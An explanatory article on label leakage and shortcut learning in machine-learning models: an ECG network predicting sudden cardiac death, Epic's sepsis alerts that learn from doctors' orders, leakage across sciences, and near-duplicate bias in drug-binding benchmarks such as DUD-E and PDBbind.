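An ECG contains information about a person's general health, so a network could predict sudden death fairly well by recognising old or frail patients, who are more likely to die of almost anything. Such predictions would be a poor basis for deciding who should get a defibrillator, because defibrillators can only prevent deaths from an abnormal heart rhythm, or *arrhythmia*.

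The team therefore ran what they called a placebo test. They tested the network on patients whose hearts had stopped for reasons other than an arrhythmia, and measured how well it ranked them above controls. If the network had learned to recognise general illness, it should do about as well on these patients as on those whose arrests were caused by an arrhythmia, but it should do badly if its signal was specific to arrhythmia.

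Before retraining, the network predicted non-arrhythmic deaths poorly, with an AUC of 0.585, against 0.769 for arrhythmic arrests in Taiwan. The team reported that this difference was very unlikely to be chance and described 0.585 as approaching random guessing. But the 95% confidence interval, 0.545 to 0.662, excluded 0.5, so the network probably detects some general illness too. The evidence is also limited, because only about 67 of the 4,107 Taiwanese ECGs came before an arrhythmic arrest.

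One of *Nature*'s referees noticed that sudden deaths in the Swedish results rose steeply with predicted risk, but recorded episodes of ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation did not rise as steeply. The referee asked whether the patients with the highest scores were dying of something a defibrillator could not prevent.

Obermeyer answered that doctors can record an arrhythmia only if they catch it on an ECG before it stops or kills the patient. If riskier patients die sooner, fewer of their arrhythmias will be on record. He built a simulation in which every death came from an arrhythmia, and made doctors about 10% less likely to detect it in the riskiest tenth of patients. This was enough to produce the same pattern. The simulation shows that missing records could explain the pattern, but it doesn't prove that they do. The team added both explanations to the article.

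### Different patients and different outcomes

The American and Taiwanese tests both differed from the Swedish one. The American data included 251,858 ECGs from a health system but no death certificates, so the team tested whether the network could predict a recorded episode of ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation. The Taiwanese data came from a hospital registry where investigators had studied each arrest in detail, but the patients had all come to an emergency department, and the researchers had chosen how many controls to include.

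Another referee called these tests "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer agreed that the differences made the scores harder to interpret and added warnings to the text. He kept the tests because no definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. Death certificates can be wrong, and some cardiologists who heard about the work before publication trusted the Taiwanese case reviews more. Doctors who implant defibrillators cared most about the arrhythmias that a device can treat.

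The network kept much of its accuracy both when the label came from a detailed case review and when it came from a heart monitor. This is a good argument against the idea that it had learned which patients Swedish doctors tend to record as sudden cardiac deaths, since that shortcut should have failed with these other labels.

The American score is harder to take at face value. Before retraining, the network had an AUC of 0.792 for arrhythmias in the United States and only 0.743 for the same outcome in Sweden, where it had learned. Models do not normally do better away from home. The referee suspected that the network had not learned enough from the Swedish data, but Obermeyer gave two other reasons:

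- Risk varied more among the Americans. The standard deviation of the network's predictions was 0.041, compared with 0.009 in Sweden, and it is easier to rank patients who differ a lot.
- American hospitals earn more when they record these arrhythmias, so they probably look for them more often. In Sweden, a correct prediction might count as an error because nobody had recorded the arrhythmia.

The second reason could also make the network look better than it is. If American doctors monitor their sickest patients most closely, they will find more arrhythmias in the patients to whom the network gives high scores, and the AUC will partly measure how well the network predicts who was monitored.

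The threshold also transferred less well than the ranking. At the Swedish cut-off, a predicted risk of 4.0%, the network before retraining put 22.6% of American ECGs in the high-risk group, compared with 1.8% of Swedish ones. Of these Americans, 10.9% had a recorded arrhythmia within a year, so many were at risk, but few hospitals could follow up more than a fifth of their patients. A narrower group is more practical. In the published results, the riskiest 2.2% of American ECGs had an arrhythmia rate of 29.1%, compared with 3.8% overall.

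### Drawing a riskier heartbeat

Nobody yet knew what the network was responding to. A heat map could have shown which part of the heartbeat mattered, but not what was unusual about it. The team therefore built a second network that could draw heartbeats.

The podcast Code & Cure identifies the model as a *variational autoencoder*. In this kind of model, an encoder reduces a heartbeat to a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder, g, turns the list back into a heartbeat. Training makes the copy resemble the original and keeps the lists close together, so that a small change to z produces another believable heartbeat.

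The researchers started with a real ECG from a low-risk patient and changed it in small steps to raise its predicted risk. In its simplest form, each step is

z ← z + η · ∇_z f(g(z))

Here f is the risk that the first network predicts, ∇_z f(g(z)) is the direction in which changing z raises that risk fastest, and η is the step size. Drawing the heartbeat after every step shows a low-risk heartbeat gradually becoming a high-risk one.

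The decoder is essential because changing the ECG directly, in whatever way raised the score fastest, would probably have produced an adversarial example, which would mean nothing to a cardiologist. Changing z instead limits the researchers to heartbeats that the decoder can generate, and it learned to generate them from real ones.

Many of the changes were already familiar to cardiologists, such as a shift in the overall direction of the electrical signal, but one in the lead called aVL was new. This lead records the heart's signal from the direction of the left shoulder. Normally, its R wave drops sharply into the S wave. In the high-risk versions, the end of the R wave was slurred, so the line sloped down gradually and the S wave disappeared. The referee who had called the foreign tests "forced" was surprised that one lead mattered so much and asked whether the result was repeatable. Obermeyer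 replied that the team had run the experiment several times and that aVL had consistently shown the most visible change.

### Measuring the slur

A picture from a generator is only a hypothesis, as with the altered photographs of retinas. To test it, the team used two measures that they could calculate from any ECG. The *first difference* is the change in voltage from one moment to the next, and the *second difference* is the change in that change. Slurring makes both smaller in magnitude. Suppose the voltage at four successive moments after the peak is 10, 2, −4 and 0 units in a normal heartbeat. The first differences are −8, −6 and 4, and the second differences are 2 and 10. In a slurred heartbeat, the voltages might be 10, 7, 4 and 2, which gives first differences of −3, −3 and −2, and second differences of 0 and 1.

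A referee pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL also occurs in left anterior fascicular block, a known conduction fault in the heart that doctors recognise by the direction of the electrical signal. The slur might therefore only be a sign of this block. The team put both the slur and the signal's direction in one regression, along with heart rate and the standard time intervals. When the first difference in aVL was one standard deviation smaller, the yearly risk of sudden death was about 0.10 percentage points higher, against an average risk of 0.52%. The corresponding figure for the signal's direction was about 0.08. At least by this measure, the slur adds information beyond the signal's direction. The second difference in aVL had no clear link with sudden death once the other factors were included, though it did have one with recorded arrhythmias.

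To investigate why one lead should matter so much, the team trained twelve new networks, each on a single lead, and calculated the two differences in every lead. This produced a result they had not expected. The table gives some of the results, all from before the final retraining.

| Information used | AUC for sudden death | Yearly sudden death rate in the riskiest 1.8% |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve leads | 0.84 | 6.1% |
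| Lead V5 only | 0.82 | 4.7% |
| Lead aVL only | 0.79 | 3.0% |
| First difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.4% |
| Second difference in aVL | 0.58 | 1.6% |

A network given only aVL did slightly worse than one given only V5, a lead from the side of the chest. The differences also predicted sudden death about as well in most other leads as in aVL. The information is therefore spread across the ECG, although people notice the change in aVL. Some of this is expected because the machine calculates aVL from two other leads, as (I − III)/2, so anything in aVL must also be present in at least one of them. That cannot explain the result for V5, which has its own electrode. Obermeyer suggests that the cause is a diffuse process in the heart muscle.

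The marker also accounts for only a small part of what the network can do. Its AUC of 0.58 is much closer to the 0.5 expected from guessing than to the network's 0.84. A cardiologist who learned to spot the slur would have one new sign to consider but would still not match the network. Obermeyer says the team highlighted the slur because it might suggest what is wrong with the heart, and that the full model is much richer than any one feature.

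One possible explanation for the sign is fibrosis, a kind of scarring. Scientific American reports that some high-risk patients also had MRI scans, which showed faint, widespread scarring that could slow and break up the electrical signal. Nobody has confirmed this with biopsies.

For now, other researchers can test the marker, the readable part of the signal, more easily than the rest. The team published their code but not the network's parameters, because they were unsure how European privacy law would apply. A referee objected that this makes the work hard to reproduce. Researchers can still calculate the two differences in their own ECGs and check whether they predict sudden death.

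### The case for giving these patients defibrillators

Some patients in the records already had defibrillators, which allowed the team to estimate whether the devices help people with high-risk ECGs. They could not simply compare patients with and without one, because doctors choose who gets it. Instead they fitted a regression of the form

death = a + b·H + c·D + d·(H × D)

where H is 1 for a high-risk ECG and D is 1 for a defibrillator. The last term captures any difference among high-risk patients with a device beyond what their risk and their device would each predict separately.

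Suppose that in a year, 2% of low-risk patients without a device die, as do 3% of low-risk patients with one and 20% of high-risk patients without one. The first two figures suggest that doctors give devices to slightly sicker patients, so we would expect 20 + 3 − 2 = 21% of high-risk patients with a device to die. If only 10% die, d is −11 points, and deaths are 52% lower than expected.

The published article gives the reduction as 54.4%. HCPLive's *New AI Tool May Effectively Predict Sudden Cardiac Arrest Risk* (2026) describes it as a lower chance of dying, whereas Patient Care Online limits it to sudden cardiac death. The referees saw an estimate of 60.3%, for death from any cause.

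One referee distrusted the method because it also found that, outside the high-risk group, patients with defibrillators were *more* likely to die suddenly, which looked absurd. Obermeyer attributed this to selection, since doctors know things about their patients that the ECG does not show and implant defibrillators in those they fear will die suddenly. He also pointed out that the same method, applied to patients with a reduced ejection fraction, estimates a benefit close to the one found in randomised trials.

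This check is reassuring about patients with a reduced ejection fraction, but doctors may have chosen who received a device differently in the new group. No guideline recommended implanting devices in people with high-risk ECGs, so those who received one did so for some other reason. Doctors also tend not to operate on patients they expect to die soon of another disease, which would make the devices look more effective than they are. Another referee asked for a clearer warning about such unmeasured differences, and the team added one. They say only randomised trials can settle the question.

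For now, Obermeyer proposes using the network to choose patients for more tests. His team is working with hospitals to find people with high-risk ECGs and offer them a patch that monitors the heart continuously. A patient flagged by mistake would then have the inconvenience of wearing a patch instead of an unnecessary operation. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai who co-wrote the Portland study but was not involved in this one, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to select patients for defibrillators.

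### Randomised trials of other ECG models

Nobody has yet run a randomised trial of the sudden-death model, but researchers have run trials of other models that read ECGs. In the EAGLE trial, published in 2021, Yao and colleagues tested a network that estimates from an ECG whether a patient has a low ejection fraction. They randomly assigned 120 primary care teams in the United States, with 22,641 patients, either to see the network's results or to work as usual. A positive result prompted the doctor to consider ordering an ultrasound.

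Within 90 days, doctors diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients whose teams saw the network's results and in 1.6% of the others, or about five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Among patients with a positive result, the rates were 19.5% and 14.5%. The trial did not establish whether the extra diagnoses helped anyone live longer. A prediction of low ejection fraction is also easier to act on than a prediction of sudden death, because a doctor who doubts it can check it with an ultrasound the same week. No test can confirm that a patient would have died suddenly next year.

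A 2024 trial in Taiwan by Lin and colleagues did measure deaths. Their network used ECGs to predict hospital patients' risk of dying and sent the doctor a warning if the risk was high. The researchers randomly assigned 39 doctors, who treated 15,965 patients, to receive the warnings or not. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without, a reduction of about 17% in the death rate. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 1% to a 30% reduction, so the true effect could be very small.

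Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who also received more intensive care when their doctors got warnings. This fits the idea that the warnings saved lives by drawing attention to the right patients. The doctors did not need to know which features of the ECG had triggered a warning, since they could examine the patient themselves. But there were only 39 doctors, so a few unusually good or attentive ones could have influenced the result. Hospitals with different staffing might also be unable to respond in the same way.

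The largest trial is TRICORDER, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. It tested a stethoscope that also records a single-lead ECG and uses three algorithms to look for heart failure, irregular rhythms and valve disease. According to NDTV's *AI-Enabled Stethoscopes May Boost Diagnosis Of Heart Diseases*, the trial involved 205 general practices in the UK with more than 1.5 million registered patients. Practices with the stethoscope detected heart failure at about the same overall rate as practices without it.

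Among patients whom doctors examined with the device, detection of heart failure was nearly twice as high. That comparison was not randomised, so doctors may have used the stethoscope on patients they already suspected of having heart disease. They used it for fewer than 13,000 examinations in a year, so even a real benefit would barely have changed the detection rate for whole practices. Many practices used the device less over time, and they blamed the extra work and poor links with their electronic records.

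## Sepsis alerts and the traces of treatment in hospital records

An ECG measures the patient's body, but a hospital's electronic record also includes what staff have done, such as ordering tests and giving drugs. A model trained on these records can therefore predict a disease from signs that staff are already treating it.

*Sepsis* is life-threatening organ dysfunction due to infection. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that it contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Antibiotics and fluids work best when started early, but the first signs, such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in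 mortality.

### An alert that follows the doctor

The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use. Epic built the first version from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It is a logistic regression, which calculates a risk p from a list of facts x₁ to x_k in the patient's record:

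p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_k·x_k))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. The facts include vital signs and laboratory results, but also whether the patient has received antibiotics. The software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff if it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

Suppose the weight for antibiotics is 1.5. When a doctor prescribes them, the odds of sepsis in the formula rise 4.5-fold, although nothing in the patient's body has changed. If the score is simply this risk in percent and the alert threshold is 6, an invented morning might go like this:

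| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Pulse and temperature are normal | 2 |
| 10:00 | A nurse finds the patient shivering and confused | 3 |
| 10:15 | A doctor orders a lactate test and blood cultures, both common when sepsis is suspected | 5 |
| 10:25 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 19 (alert) |
| 11:10 | Blood pressure falls and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 35 |

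The doctor had ordered the first tests ten minutes before the alert, but a test that compares the alert with the formal criteria would count it as a correct prediction, 45 minutes early. This is label leakage, like the chest drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung, but here the leak depends on timing. The same antibiotic order would be a legitimate input for a model that predicted how long the patient would stay in hospital.

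### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an external test of the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model generated alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time (7% of sepsis cases), the group an alert could most clearly have helped. If staff had reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare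 Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic replied that Michigan's threshold was low, which would produce more false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer, but it would also have missed more cases. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but its definition, based on billing codes alone, is imprecise. These codes also depend on a doctor having recognised sepsis, so a model trained on them learns which patients doctors diagnosed.

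### Scoring only the predictions that came first

The Michigan test excluded predictions made after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but it kept earlier predictions even if a doctor had already acted. Kamran and colleagues measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The earliest cut-off was the time of the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture, if that order came before the patient met the criteria.

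| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, a doctor who picked patients at random would have done about as well as the model at the last cut-off.

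In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the criteria. Among patients who had each order, the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before the criteria were met, the median blood culture 46 minutes before and the median lactate test 43 minutes before. The researchers then tested the model using only the scores from before a given type of order. Excluding scores after blood cultures made the largest difference, lowering the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, while doing the same for fluids lowered it only to 0.61. Doctors may order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says in University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) that her team suspects some of the model's data encodes this suspicion.

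The suspicion probably doesn't account for the whole fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves less information. The median sepsis patient had 79 orders on record when the criteria were met but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop was 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so having less and earlier data could explain more than half of the fall in Epic's model.

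The length of the record may also matter. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, whereas the median patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours and had far more chances to reach a high score. This could push an AUC below 0.5 even if the scores carried a little information about sepsis. The study is good evidence that the alerts rarely gave Michigan's doctors new information, but weaker evidence about how much of the signal came from the doctors' orders.

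### What changed in the second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it using the *Sepsis-3* clinical definition, which requires a suspected infection and a measured decline in organ function, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. The inputs still include medication and procedures. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

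In the first published results, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) reported an AUC of 0.90 for the new version in the emergency department of a safety-net hospital, where the old version reached 0.77. Wong and colleagues then tested the new version in four health systems that had retrained it. Dutta and colleagues ran another retrained copy in nine hospitals without showing doctors its scores. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same with Epic's general version in three hospitals.

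| Evaluation | Visits | AUC for the highest score per visit | AUC for individual scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

The new version also did much better on the test the old one had failed. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The median warning for correctly flagged patients came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the health system. Dutta and colleagues found no drop under Sepsis-3 when they cut off the scores at blood cultures or antibiotics. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they cut off the scores at the first lactate test, although they conclude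 that performance did not degrade significantly. Their measure of precision rose at the same cut-off, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too.

These results still depend partly on doctors' decisions, because Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if somebody orders a culture and antibiotics. A model that predicts this label therefore partly predicts whom doctors will treat. Patients with untreated sepsis count as not having it, so the model gets no credit for finding them. Doctors in the four health systems also saw the alerts, which might have prompted some of the orders that later made those alerts count as correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small because sepsis rates did not change and the old model had already been sending alerts.

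The AUCs are also high partly because they include easy comparisons. About two thirds of the visits in the study by Dutta and colleagues were by emergency patients who went home the same day. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75.

Tuttle and colleagues explain why scoring each visit by its highest number can overstate a model's accuracy. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, but the highest in the whole stay for everyone else. The stays without sepsis had a median length of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When they instead made hourly comparisons between patients who had been in hospital equally long, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, as many hospitals do, lowered the AUC to 0.53.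 The two other evaluations had better results for individual scores, perhaps because those hospitals had retrained the model, or because the evaluations did not compare patients hour by hour.

Even a correct alert before sepsis onset may come after clinicians would have started treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. In two of the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median alert came less than 7 hours before onset. Reading a short description of a case is easier than noticing the same patient on a busy ward, but the survey suggests that counting any alert before onset as early is lenient.

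### Learning from patients or from doctors

In 2021, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues studied how much a model could predict from clinicians' behaviour alone. They trained networks on administrative data from 42.9 million hospital admissions, without vital signs or test results. The networks received demographic data, information available at admission and the items the hospital charged for on the first day. A charge for a test shows that someone ordered it, but doesn't show the result.

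The networks achieved an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days, close to the scores of published models that use the full medical record. The full-record models may also have learned mainly from doctors' decisions, or physiology and decisions may contain much the same information, since doctors order tests because of what they see in the patient. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It still provides a useful benchmark, because a model that does no better than one trained on charges offers little evidence that it has learned something doctors don't know.

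Agniel, Kohane and Weber had found a similar pattern in 2018, in the records of two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the test predicted three-year survival better than the result did. Timing can reflect a doctor's concern, since a doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient.

Whether this is a fault depends on who will use the prediction. A manager planning next week's beds needs an accurate forecast, even if the doctors could have made it themselves. A prediction based on one clinician's concern can also inform other clinicians. The CONCERN system looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, such as vital signs checked more often than usual, and passes the resulting risk score to the rest of the team. Rossetti and colleagues tested it in 2025 in a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use it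 or to continue as usual. Across 60,893 stays, patients in units with the system had a 35.6% lower risk of dying at any given time. They were also 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, perhaps because staff responded sooner.

Such a signal is useful only while clinicians' ordering habits stay the same. If a hospital started ordering a lactate test for every new patient, an order would no longer indicate that a clinician suspected sepsis, and a model that relied on it would raise false alarms even though sepsis itself had not changed.

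### Evidence that alerts save lives

A model's AUC doesn't establish whether its alerts help patients. The best-known favourable evidence comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 people with sepsis for whom the system had raised an alert before clinicians started antibiotics, which avoids the problem that Kamran and colleagues later found in Epic's model.

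The researchers compared patients whose doctor or other provider confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose alerts nobody confirmed in that time. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7%. A companion study found that the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours sooner when a provider confirmed the alert promptly. It also found that the system caught 82% of sepsis cases and that providers evaluated 89% of its alerts.

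But every patient in the comparison had an alert, so the result estimates the benefit of a quick response, not of having the system. Doctors chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed typical cases faster than confusing ones, which can be more dangerous. A well-staffed ward might both answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways. Adjustment can correct for such differences only if they are in the record.

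*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a deep-learning model developed at the University of California San Diego. To guard against distribution shift, the model labels a case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction if the patient's data look too unlike the training data. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 sepsis patients in two emergency departments, comparing those treated in the 705 days before nurses began to receive COMPOSER's alerts with those treated in the 145 days after.

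They used the earlier data to forecast what would have happened without the alerts. Actual mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative reduction of 17%. Completion of the recommended set of early sepsis treatments rose by 5.0 points. This design does compare having the system with not having it, but anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. For example, the earlier period included several waves of COVID-19.

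Alerts can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis and 110 die, a rate of 11.0%. After the alerts begin, doctors order more cultures and antibiotics, so another 150 patients with mild cases are counted, of whom two die. Mortality is now 112 out of 1,150, or 9.7%, although the alerts saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a before-and-after study of Epic's own model, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. Nothing indicates that this change in counting explains all of COMPOSER's result, but only random assignment could rule that out.

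One small randomised trial tested alerts from Epic's original model. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to usual care or to care in which doctors saw the model's flag and a pharmacist was notified. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Even a model that mostly flags patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis could shorten this time, because the alert brings in a pharmacist who can get the drug to the patient faster. The trial was too small to show whether the alerts prevent deaths.

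### The same mistake in other sciences

Researchers outside medicine also report high scores that depend on information the model should not have had. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 fields in which someone had found such leakage, affecting 294 papers. By 2024, their list had grown to 30 fields and 648 papers. These counts don't measure how common leakage is, because they include only papers that somebody checked.

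Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than label leakage and sort it into eight types, which fall into three groups:

- The researchers do not keep the training and test data apart. They may have no test set at all, process both sets together, choose features using both, or leave duplicates of the same case in each.
- The model uses a feature that stands in for the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure.
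- The test data do not represent the cases that matter. The model may train on later events and be tested on earlier ones, the two sets may contain related cases (patients from one family, or near-identical molecules), or the researchers may have left out the difficult cases.

The Epic model's use of antibiotics belongs in the second group.

As a worked example, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression for this, but several recent papers claimed that more complex models, such as random forests, were far better. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of the 12 papers they checked, and those four were the ones that claimed a large advantage for complex models.

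In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together, with a method that took account of whether a war had broken out. Suppose many countries have no figure for economic growth. The method might fill in about −3% for country-years in which a war began and +2% for peaceful ones, because those values are typical of each group. The filled-in figures then reveal the outcome in the test data. A random forest can easily use this because it can pick out values in a narrow range around −3%, whereas a logistic regression can only give growth a single weight. Two other papers reused the same data and so had the same error.

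Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the mistakes, the complex models did no better in any meaningful way than the decades-old logistic regressions.

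## Drug-binding predictions and test sets that resemble the training data

Near-identical molecules in the training and test data have inflated test scores in drug research for years. Kapoor and Narayanan list this as a kind of leakage. Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. Chemists call the small molecule a *ligand*, the protein its *target* and the two together a *complex*. The ligand usually sits in a hollow in the protein called the *binding pocket*. Because laboratory tests are slow and expensive, researchers train models to predict whether a ligand will bind, how strongly, or in what position.

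The strength of binding is called *affinity*. Chemists measure it as a concentration K, which is lower for ligands that bind more tightly, and usually report it as pK = −log₁₀ K. A ligand with a K of one nanomolar (10⁻⁹ moles per litre) has a pK of 9, and each extra unit of pK means ten times tighter binding. The position of the ligand is called its *pose*. Researchers commonly count a predicted pose as correct if the root-mean-square distance between its atoms and their measured positions is no more than about 2 ångströms (2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres).

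### Splitting by chance, date or similarity

Developers can split their data by date instead of at random, training on older complexes and testing on newer ones. They can also split by similarity, grouping related molecules or proteins and placing each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. For example, they may group molecules that share a *scaffold*, the core to which chemists attach different side groups.

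Suppose a collection has 1,000 complexes in 200 groups of five near-duplicates, and pK values within a group differ by at most 0.2. A program that learns nothing about chemistry stores the training complexes and gives each test complex the pK of the most similar one. If developers put a random fifth of the complexes in the test set, the chance that all four relatives of a test complex are also there is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The program's predictions are therefore within 0.2 of the true pK for at least 99.8% of the test set. If developers instead put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, the program can only copy the pK of an unrelated complex.

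Splitting by date doesn't necessarily prevent this, because chemists often spend years making variants of the same molecule for the same protein.

### Predicting binding without the protein

In *virtual screening*, a program ranks a large library of compounds by how likely they are to bind a target. DUD-E, a widely used collection for testing such programs, covers 102 target proteins. It contains 22,886 *actives*, which are compounds known to bind these proteins, and more than a million *decoys*, which presumably do not. Its makers chose decoys that resemble the actives in physical properties but differ in chemical structure.

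In *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019) trained a separate network for each protein on half of its actives and 500 decoys. The input was a three-dimensional grid showing the atoms of the protein and of the ligand in its pocket. The average AUC was 0.98 on the other actives and another 500 decoys. When they replaced the protein with a single dummy atom and trained the networks again, the average AUC was still 0.98.

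This is an *input-removal test*. If a network predicts binding equally well without the protein, it is not relying on how the ligand fits into the protein. But every compound in these tests was paired with the same protein, so a network could succeed by learning only what that protein's ligands look like. So Chen and colleagues also trained networks on ten proteins together and tested them on the other 92. The protein should matter more here, because a compound that binds one protein may not bind another. The networks had an average AUC of 0.80 with or without the protein.

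The researchers traced the scores to two biases. *Analogue bias* arises because many compounds known to bind a protein are variants of one another. *Decoy bias* arises because DUD-E's makers, to avoid decoys that might really bind, discarded the 75% of candidate decoys that most resembled each active. This left actives and decoys different enough that even a simple method could tell them apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a compound the label of the most similar training compounds, had an AUC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins.

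To separate the two biases, Chen and colleagues built a second test in which the decoys for each protein were actives of other proteins. They applied each network trained without protein information to every target:

| Protein used in the test | Average AUC with DUD-E decoys | Average AUC with other proteins' actives as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.84 | 0.68 |
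| Different, with a different function | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The networks did no better than guessing when both biases were removed (bottom right cell). Analogue bias can still help a chemist who wants more compounds like the known ones. Decoy bias is of no use outside DUD-E, because people don't prepare real compound libraries by removing compounds that resemble the drugs they hope to find.

### Near-duplicates in PDBbind

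The main source of training data for predicting affinity is PDBbind, whose 2020 version has 19,443 complexes with measured structures and affinities. The usual test set is CASF-2016, which has 285 complexes. *Physical priors improve performance of structure-based binding affinity models* explains that these were selected from PDBbind's better structures. Developers remove the 285 complexes before training, but very similar complexes can remain in the training data.

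Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, compared every test complex with every training complex using four measures:

- the TM score, which compares the shapes of the two proteins and runs from 0 to 1;
- the Tanimoto score T, which compares the chemical structures of the two ligands and also runs from 0 to 1;
- the distance r in ångströms between the two ligands once the proteins are lined up;
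- the difference in pK.

They counted two complexes as near-duplicates if all of these were true:

TM > 0.8

T + (1 − r) > 0.8

|difference in pK| < 1

The second condition allows ligands to be farther apart if they are more chemically similar. Two ligands with a similarity score of T = 1 may be up to 1.2 ångströms apart, but two with T = 0.6 must be within 0.8 ångströms. Nearly 600 pairs of training and test complexes met the conditions, and 49% of the test complexes belonged to at least one such pair.

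Graber and colleagues then wrote a program, much like the one in the example above, that averaged the pK values of the five most similar training complexes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values, and its error was competitive with that of some published neural networks. A version that ignored the protein and compared only the ligands had a correlation of 0.71.

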